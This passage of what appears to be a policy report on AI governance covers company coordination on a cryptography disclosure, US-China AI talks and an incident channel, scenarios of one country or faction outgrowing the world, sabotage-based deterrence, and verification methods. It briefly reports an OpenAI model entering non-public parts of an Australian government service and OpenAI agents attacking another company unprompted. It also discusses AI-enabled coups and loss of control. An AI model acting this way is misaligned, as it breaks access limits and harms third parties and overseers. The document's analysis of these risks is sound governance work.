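Anthropic and OpenAI have coordinated quickly on a different problem. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Constantin reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) that they will not publish their methods.

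Both companies also moved up the date for switching their own systems to newer standards, which use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They had expected the switch to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The researchers made the discoveries only "in recent months", so the two rivals settled on a common position much faster than governments usually agree on a treaty.

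This was easier than pacing because the companies' interests hardly conflicted. Each is safer if it replaces its own vulnerable cryptography, whatever the other does. Publishing an attack would endanger the publisher's own systems and customers, and everyone would see who had done it. Security researchers already customarily warned defenders before disclosing a flaw, and the government could mediate. The companies also didn't have to hold back any product, so the arrangement carries much less antitrust risk than a limit on progress would.

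Pacing would require each company to hold back its own product without being able to see what its rivals are doing. It also has no clear end, because nobody knows when safety research will have caught up. Secrecy about the attacks, by contrast, matters most until people have replaced the vulnerable systems. But even this easier agreement would not stop another developer from finding the same weaknesses and using them before the replacement is complete. The companies acknowledged this risk by noting that American laboratories are not the only ones.

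### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf argues that Anthropic was ahead in the race, would benefit from its own proposals, and could change them whenever they got in its way. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors are there because governments require it. Karpf also points out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators who earn a fifth as much may eventually apply for one. Karpf thinks the closer comparison is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to restrain its client Enron.

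METR's public disagreement about the warning threshold is some evidence against this, since a captured evaluator would probably have kept quiet. But METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and its access depends on Anthropic's consent. Karpf is less fair in suggesting that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had called in June for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Karpf would reply that Amodei favours rules that Anthropic already follows and that its rivals would have to pay to adopt.

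Whether pacing protects incumbents depends on the rules. A limit on only the most capable models would restrict the leaders most and let smaller companies catch up. Requiring expensive audits of every developer would favor large companies, which can more easily afford them. An agreement among the leaders could also give them regular opportunities to discuss prices and customers, which is a good reason for officials to attend their meetings.

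On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold its shares, the Center for AI Safety and other critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They said Anthropic was racing to build AI that improves itself while it warned that such AI could escape human control, and that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed within a week. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) describes the signatories as a rare coalition.

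Amodei had already answered this kind of charge in September. He argued that if careful companies refused to build the technology, the world would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would control it, so Anthropic tries to build it carefully and get companies to compete on safety. But any company in a race can say that it is better than whoever would replace it. The claim would be more convincing if Anthropic said what it would give up, and for how long, provided its rivals did the same.

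The critics do not offer a common alternative. The signatories include Nate Soares, who has argued for halting the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who has campaigned to speed AI up. They agree that Anthropic should not be trusted to set the pace, but would probably disagree on what it should be.

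## What governments have agreed on AI

A company can't make developers in another country slow down, so the last of Amodei's three steps depends on governments. The United States and China matter most, because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI. They have agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit how capable it becomes.

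Agreements bind governments to very different degrees. A statement records a shared belief. A channel gives officials a way to talk but doesn't commit them to any particular action. A rule forbids or requires something, and some rules also let others check who is complying.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

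Xi then visited Washington. On the day of the main meeting, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The visit still produced two agreements on AI, and each government published its own text. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

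| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

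Trump prefers to use "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems that greatly outperform people. This broad usage does no harm while the two governments are only exchanging views, but a rule would need one definition of the systems it covers.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the working-level contacts could make relations more stable.

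The incident channel is the more practical of the two AI agreements, because AI systems have already crossed borders by accident. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American model did this to a Chinese ministry, China might take it for an attack. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

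Without such rules, each government will report an incident only when that seems to be in its interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 50 points if its rival misread an incident. If it says nothing, there is a 20% chance that the rival notices the incident and misreads it, for an expected loss of 10. Reporting lowers that chance to 5% but reveals a weakness, which adds a loss of 4. The expected loss is then 6.5, so the government does better to report. If the chance under silence is only 10%, the expected loss from silence is 5, and the government does better to keep quiet. Governments would therefore mostly report incidents that their rivals were likely to find anyway. The channel could prevent a war that neither side wants, but it would reveal little about what either side is hiding.

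The receiving government also has to decide whether to believe the message, because a government that attacked on purpose could call to say it was an accident.

### Whether the November dialogue took place

In early October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention this topic.

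A week later the governments still had not announced a date, and neither appears to have announced since then that the dialogue met in November. Officials may have met privately, or may count the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange, but the two governments have published no findings, shared tests or next steps.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they decided differ:

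| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Xi, according to Xinhua | The two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |
| Trump, speaking to NBC | Both leaders favour "minimum guardrails", which they did not define |
| Bessent, speaking to CNBC | Both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no commitment about military AI. Trump's remark comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Bessent's from AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders may well have agreed on what Bessent described, since it is close to what Xi says in public and to what Biden and Xi said about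 nuclear weapons. But only the U.S. side has described the commitment, so China could easily disown it.

Bessent's own wording also varied. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous in "major" actions. A drone choosing one target might fall under the first limit but not the second. Even the first limit doesn't define involvement, so an officer who has five seconds to approve a list of targets could count as involved despite having little control.

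Bessent thinks competition for AI supremacy won't affect the agreement. I doubt this, because waiting for a human takes time, and a military that fears losing a fast battle has a reason to stop waiting. Compliance would also be extremely hard to check. Inspectors would need to see how a military's command system works, which is about the most useful thing an enemy could learn. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Even unverified, the promise may still help if it shapes how each military trains its officers.

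### Competition in the same months

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they could not buy. The most advanced American chip China can still buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He added that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that China was many years behind.

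The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When asked about it on 16 November, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI, according to China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

The United States and China face a security dilemma. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. China could just as easily see the chip restrictions as an attempt to keep it permanently weaker, and speed up its own programme in response.

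The restrictions could still make a later agreement more workable. As in Gan's model, keeping China's computing power lower would give the United States longer to respond to cheating. But it would also make China less willing to sign, since a pause would lock in its disadvantage.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He also spoke of harmful elements that need careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So he objects more to international rules than to control in general, and his government has gone further in controlling AI at home than his remarks suggest.

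An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which American companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

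This is the strongest control on frontier AI the United States has, because officials can look at a model and stop it. But it applies mainly at release, while much of the danger that worried Amodei comes from models companies use internally. It also does little to reassure China. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to disclose information about the arrangement, so a foreign government can't tell what the tests cover or whether a model has ever failed one.

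### Britain's compact and China's organisation

Other governments want broader agreements. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain plans to use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

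Independent checks and disclosure would be more useful than another statement about human control, because rivals could build on them later. However, the G20 works by consensus and Trump opposes global regulation. Britain may have to choose between a compact weak enough for everyone to sign and a stronger one that leaves out the United States, and with it most of the leading developers. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, so Britain can't yet offer its own rules as a model.

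China has proposed a permanent body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced it in Shanghai in July 2025. To see how it would fit among existing institutions, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other bodies and agreements. They scored how much weight each one's founding documents put on various principles, from 0 to 1, and combined five of the scores:

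orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also gave each body a point for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership:

| Body or agreement | Who can join | Orientation | Organisation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 3 |
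| G7 Hiroshima Process | States with shared values | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global body both admits every state, without testing its values, and puts development first. Such a body could appeal to countries that Western groups have left out and that have little AI of their own.

The orientation score is a weaker measure of safety than it seems. Because the formula subtracts safety, a body that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none to rights, would also score +2.0. China's plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. The comparison is also uneven, since Guey and colleagues inferred WAICO's intentions from a founding announcement and those of several others from negotiated legal texts. As of June 2026, WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose, but nobody had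 settled who would pay for it or how it would make decisions.

Competing institutions can be useful because they can try different rules, and a country that distrusts one can join another. But dissatisfied states also create new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones, and Guey and colleagues interpret WAICO this way. For slowing frontier AI, the number of members matters less than whether the United States and China belong to the same body. A values test will probably keep China out of Western groups, and the United States is unlikely to join an organisation that China founded. Both countries already belong to the United Nations, which China's Foreign Ministry said in September should play the central role, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

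Wider membership would matter more once the two governments had a limit to enforce. An AI developer might move its work to a country outside the agreement, just as slave traders escaped British searches by switching flags, though moving a large data centre is much harder than changing a ship's flag.

### How far each step has come

| Step | Kind of agreement | Stage reached by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
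| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Statement | Danger recognised, by 28 countries including the US and China |
| US–China dialogue | Channel | One session held in September; none announced for November |
| Incident channel | Channel | Agreed, with no published threshold or staff |
| Humans in major military decisions | Statement | Described by the US; absent from Xinhua's account |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed principles | Proposed for 2027 |
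| WAICO | Proposed organisation | Proposed, with little organisation as of June |
| American testing before release | National rule in practice | Working, but details unpublished and no foreign access |

In three years, governments have gone from recognising the danger to setting up ways to discuss it, which is not especially slow. The five restraints on earlier technologies that took effect needed a median of 15 years from recognition of the danger to entry into force. At that pace, an AI agreement would take effect in 2038, and even at the pace of the naval limits it would do so in 2030. The interval from formal proposal to entry into force is shorter, but neither the United States nor China has yet formally proposed a limit on frontier AI.

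Governments can set up communication channels quickly because they give up little by doing so. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The hotline probably made the intervening years safer, but it didn't stop either country from building thousands more warheads.

### Two designs for a binding deal

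In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. So to get from talks to a limit, they argue, the United States should offer a deal in which both countries pace their AI development, and threaten to throttle China with trade restrictions if it refuses.

Whether China accepts a deal depends on both the terms offered and the restrictions threatened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unrestricted race is worth 6 to China, a deal between equals 5, and a deal that keeps it second 3. China would reject both deals. If American restrictions would lower the value of racing to 4, China would accept the equal deal but still reject the unequal one. It would accept the unequal deal only if the restrictions would lower the value of racing below 3, making it worse than staying second permanently.

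I think the strongest objection is that China has little reason to trust the offer. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the punishment by agreeing, and the United States has already imposed many restrictions with the stated aim of keeping its lead. If China expected these restrictions to continue under a deal, the equal deal might be worth only 3 to it, and it would do better to race. The United States could lift some restrictions each time China met specific terms, but that would give up some of the computing advantage that makes a pause safe for the United States.

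The threat may also weaken over time, because every restriction gives China another reason to make its own chips. If Bessent is right about how far behind China is, the United States has some years left. In the meantime, China can retaliate. After the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which many high-technology products need.

The AI Futures Project published its own design, called Plan A, in July 2026. The plan's main difficulty is lasting long enough, since the pause that Gan tested broke down just over halfway through.

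Any binding pause would also require the United States and China to agree on whether inspections or the pause itself comes first, and either order favours one side. Before either country can safely stop, it needs to know where the other's large computing clusters are and what they are used for. If inspections come first, China has to reveal its data centres while the United States is still ahead and free to race. If the pause comes first, the United States has to give up its lead before it can check that China has stopped. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over the same sequence in 1946 and never resolved it.

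The two countries could avoid part of this problem by moving in small steps, starting with facilities that are already hard to hide. A large data centre uses a lot of power and shows up on satellite images, so both governments probably know about many of each other's. But the images don't show whether the computers inside are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Limiting the number of chips would be easier to check than limiting their use, but it would leave each country free to make better AI with the chips it already had.

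## How AI could concentrate power or make agreement easier

The United States and China have a reason to bargain only while each can help or hurt the other. AI could remove that reason by making one country far richer and stronger than everyone else. AI could also give rivals better ways to check on each other and keep their promises, which would make more bargains possible.

### How one country could outgrow the others

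Britain is the usual precedent. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised its share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from about 15% to, say, 95%. The second jump is much larger. Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% to roughly 75%, while reaching 95% would require more than 100-fold growth.

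Tom Davidson uses a smaller figure for Britain's rise, about eightfold, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). A similar rise would take the United States from about 25% of world output to about 70%.

Davidson also argues that growth itself could change. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, it could spend its output on building more of them, they would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. Most economists don't expect this, as Davidson acknowledges. In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size:

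Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets the speed. Suppose a leading bloc has 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year to begin with, while the rest of the world grows at 4%:

| Years | Leader's share if growth rates stay fixed | Leader's share if growth rates rise with output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 64% | 69% |
| 15 | 67% | 86% |
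| 16 | 67% | 93% |

With fixed rates, the bloc would need 94 years to reach 90%. The pattern in the second column can't continue for long, because the formula gives infinite output before the end of the seventeenth year and some physical limit would stop the growth first. But a modest lead could become overwhelming before that happens.

Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc made up of everyone else. The United States has a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. A country or bloc would also have to cut back trade with those it wanted to leave behind, which would reduce its own output because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden split that temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third. Even that might not be prohibitive,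 because an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

### The gap in computing power

The United States already has a large lead in computing power, the main input to AI. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. One of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

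China can't close the gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s (Nvidia chips from 2022) in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Huawei is short of fast memory, and if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Smuggling and legal sales make up part of the difference. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that an American rule from January could permit sales of up to a million H200s, which would add more computing power than Huawei will make this year. China has ordered few so far, but the size of the American lead depends partly on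 what the US government allows companies to sell.

The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, but the best Chinese models score nearly as well on tests as the best American ones. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as quoted by *US vs China*, put the gap at 2.7 percentage points, down from at least 17.5 in early 2023. The computing lead could still matter a great deal for economic growth, because it would let the United States run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model.

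### What could stop the leader

Davidson finds one objection to the growth argument fairly convincing, that laggards can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, while others can buy it, steal it or take it apart. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing, and even that graph made it easier for others to build similar systems.

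The leading country's own companies would also spread the technology. American AI companies, for example, would want to sell their models to German manufacturers, and German workers would then learn from the models how to build better robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies to friendly countries. Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, but leaves open whether it would.

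Copying might become harder later. A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that once AIs do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so leaks and spying will fall sharply. The comment adds that it won't be hard to stop the AIs from leaking. This is doubtful because in July OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being told to. Customers can also learn from a model's answers as long as its company keeps selling access.

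Nuclear weapons are the other obstacle. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence. A coalition with 5% of world output might still deter one with 95%, unless new technology could disarm it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might do that by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence work.

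The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. If Fearon is right, a country whose economy outgrew the rest would probably lead the world as Britain and the United States once did, without being able to annex its main rivals as Qin did.

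### Three strategies

Governments that take these possibilities seriously have at least three options:

| Strategy | Who gains power | What others can do | Closest historical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies keep the lead | The United States, and for a time the allies that make its chips | Steal the technology, build their own, or attack early | An alliance that becomes an empire, like Athens' |
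| Rivals threaten each other's AI projects | States that can sabotage a large data centre | Hide or fortify projects, or retaliate | Balancing |
| Rivals build advanced AI together | The project's governing council and its host | Withhold chips and experts, or leave | Voluntary union |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the first strategy in 2024. He proposed that the United States race to stay ahead, use part of its lead to work on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would neither attack before the United States succeeded nor refuse its terms afterwards. A race could also create the rival it was meant to beat. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not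 aiming for AI with general human-level abilities.

The allies have reasons to worry too. They have leverage now because the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. If the United States used AI to replace both, its allies would lose that leverage, much like the Greek cities that paid Athens instead of keeping their own ships. Davidson describes a similar problem among 100 equally rich people. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the winners could then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together. It might, but Athens' allies shared an enemy and much of their culture with Athens and still lost their independence.

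Hendrycks and colleagues call the second strategy *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A state that sees a rival racing for a monopoly on superintelligence would disable the rival's project. It could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training, then openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A state could try to protect its computers by burying them, but construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in. To keep these threats from causing a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities and promise not to fortify them.

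A capable state can sabotage a data centre without allies, which avoids the collective action problem that defeated Qin's neighbours. But it can also start a war if it misjudges what the data centre is for.

The threat of sabotage may also be too weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful bid for a monopoly is worth 100 to a state, the standoff is worth 40 and a failed bid is worth 10. The state holds back only if sabotage would stop it at least two times out of three. If its rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project, an 80% chance of daring to attack and an 80% chance of success, the combined chance is only 58%, so deterrence fails even though each step is likely. Rendall and colleagues particularly doubt that the rival would dare to attack, since it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, though the United States did risk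 nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect sabotage to slow AI development but not to halt it permanently. They also warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left as a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades either. They hope states will accept inspections to avoid sabotage, so the second strategy could lead to an agreement if it didn't lead to war first.

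The third strategy, a shared project, would let its members decide together how much to spend on safety and how fast to go. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the project would need coordination that may be unprecedented, and that it could become powerful relative to any single member. If an agreement to restrict AI could end only once a particular country joined the project, that country could keep the restrictions in force by staying out.

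Other countries would also have to trust whoever ran a joint project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for stopping development, would make the United States and China the first members of its executive council and let each check compliance independently. This reflects who has the power to break the agreement, but it would leave every other country under rules that two governments control. A project to share development would probably have a similar power structure.

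The European countries that pooled their coal and steel in 1951 are an encouraging precedent for sharing a strategic industry, but they had a common enemy and an American guarantee of their defence. In a joint AI project, the United States and China would have only the shared danger of losing control of AI, and each would have to put its best researchers and chips within the other's reach. A country that hosted all the computers could seize them, and if they were divided between two countries, either could take its half and leave.

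### A small group inside the leading state

All three strategies treat states as single actors, but a faction could also take control of a state's AI from its government. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought describes how a small group could stage a coup and then use obedient AIs to automate the government and much of the economy, which would give it unprecedented control. Rendall and colleagues see the same danger in the American strategy of staying ahead, since a monopoly meant to guard against foreign dictators could empower one at home.

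The best objection to the growth argument is that technology spreads, partly because companies compete to sell it and voters dislike cutting off friendly democracies. A coup would also weaken this objection, because the group in control could ignore both pressures, block the sales and try to outgrow the rest of the world.

Such a regime might last longer than earlier empires. Qin's dynasty fell within four years of the First Emperor's death, and values usually change when one generation replaces another. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, that they could preserve a detailed record of their original goals, and that someone could reset them if the goals drifted. A world government could use such systems to ban harmful competition and prevent an evolutionary future for a very long time, but a tyranny could also use them to stay in power.

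Ownership of the world's AI computing power is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. Davidson thinks it unlikely but plausible that one AI company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI bought $1 trillion worth of machines that could build more machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive equipment, so the company's machines would have to double every month to overtake it in nine months. If they doubled once a year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would take almost nine years, and rivals would probably catch up. Davidson has since come to think that faster doubling is more plausible.

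In the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson says that AI could also help democratic governments govern better and respond more quickly to their citizens. But AI may advance faster than democracies can build institutions to control it.

### How AI could help rivals agree

An agreement can fail because rivals can't check compliance, can't reveal what they know, can't find acceptable terms or can't bind themselves. People have proposed AI-based remedies for all four problems, but most of the methods with a track record don't involve advanced AI:

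| Problem | Methods that already work | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Checking compliance | Satellites, seismic sensors, tamper-evident cameras | AI inspectors |
| Protecting secrets | Sensors that reveal one fact; zero-knowledge proofs about digital records | Proofs covering a whole AI programme |
| Finding terms | Human diplomats and mediators | AI negotiators for each side |
| Keeping promises | Deposits held by a third party, in business | Treaty deposits; machines that enforce a treaty |

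Rivals have jointly developed verification methods before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions from their shock waves, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). A worldwide network of more than 330 facilities is now used to detect nuclear tests. AI development produces no shock wave, so inspectors would need to know what the computers are doing.

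A *zero-knowledge proof* might help, because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and decides whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced, but he hasn't learned what colour either ball is. In principle, a laboratory could similarly prove that its training records show no forbidden work while keeping its methods secret.

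Such a proof covers only the computers that the laboratory declares. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips smuggled into China by 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The difference between the low and high estimates is enough for sixteen data centres the size of Horinger, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Inspectors would have to find the undeclared chips before any proof about the declared ones could reassure a rival.

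Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a data centre by reading the code and commands on site and reporting only whether the work was allowed. The host could then erase the AI, whereas a human inspector might remember or leak what he saw. This would greatly reduce the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between catching cheats and exposing secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative, and both sides would first have to trust the AI's own code.

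A programming contest in 2015 showed how hard that could be. As Assadi recounts, entrants wrote software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. It had to compare an object with a real warhead and answer only yes or no, so that a country could get credit for dismantling a warhead without revealing its design. Entrants also had to hide a flaw from expert judges who read the code. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A programming language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does might have prevented that trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had proved.

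AI could also help negotiators foresee the consequences of their choices. Assadi suggests that Germany, Russia and Austria might have avoided the First World War if their leaders had expected a total war instead of a limited one. Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, imagines AI advocates that learn what each party wants and search for deals at a scale no human team could manage. Nobody has shown that such advocates would help with a treaty that states depend on for their survival.

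On commitments, Assadi cites a proposal that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit money, which they lose if they break the treaty. Suppose a country would gain $10 billion by cheating and inspectors would catch it half the time. A deposit of $20 billion would cancel the expected gain. No deposit is large enough if cheating would let a country dominate everyone else, because that country could take the money back by force. More speculatively, rivals could jointly build robots that enforce the treaty automatically, but either side might hide a flaw in them, as the contest winner did.

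If AI made everyone much richer, rivals might also have less reason to fight. Suppose each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Two sides can split the wealth equally or fight, which leaves the winner with everything and the loser with 1. If the total is 4, a side prefers the split when its chance of winning is below 50%. If the total is 100, it prefers the split when its chance is below about 85%, because winning the other half would add little satisfaction and losing would be terrible. Assadi warns that this result depends on human psychology as it is today. The argument also applies better to money than to security, since a government that fears its neighbour cares about having more than the neighbour does.

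### Tools that also strengthen competitors

The same abilities could make rivals more dangerous to each other. An AI that understands what the other side wants can use that knowledge to find a fair deal or to deceive more effectively. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that AI systems out-persuade expert humans. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate easily by showing each other their code, but Assadi replies that the workings of a large neural network may be as obscure to AIs as human brains are to us. Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour openness over deception.

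Ammann is more hopeful, and argues that coordination is a competitive advantage, so competition will favour the tools and values that support it. That is true of a coalition with outside rivals, but if the Price equation is a guide, it is not true of an agreement that includes everyone. AI that improves cooperation within the United States and within China, but not between them, could make them stronger rivals.

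However, some tools give a competitor less of an advantage than others. A better general model helps its owner whatever anyone else does, while a method for proving that a data centre is obeying a limit is of little use in winning a race but benefits both sides if both trust it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that countries therefore have a reason to develop verification together. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen weapon or an accidental launch on either side would have endangered both.

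Even then, the verification tools have to be ready in time. The joint test of 1988 came 14 years after the two governments signed the treaty it concerned, in 1974. AI could speed up work on verification, but it is also speeding up the development that verification is supposed to check. Companies can sell a more capable model as soon as they finish it, but few customers will pay for verification tools before there is a treaty, so governments would probably have to fund them in advance.
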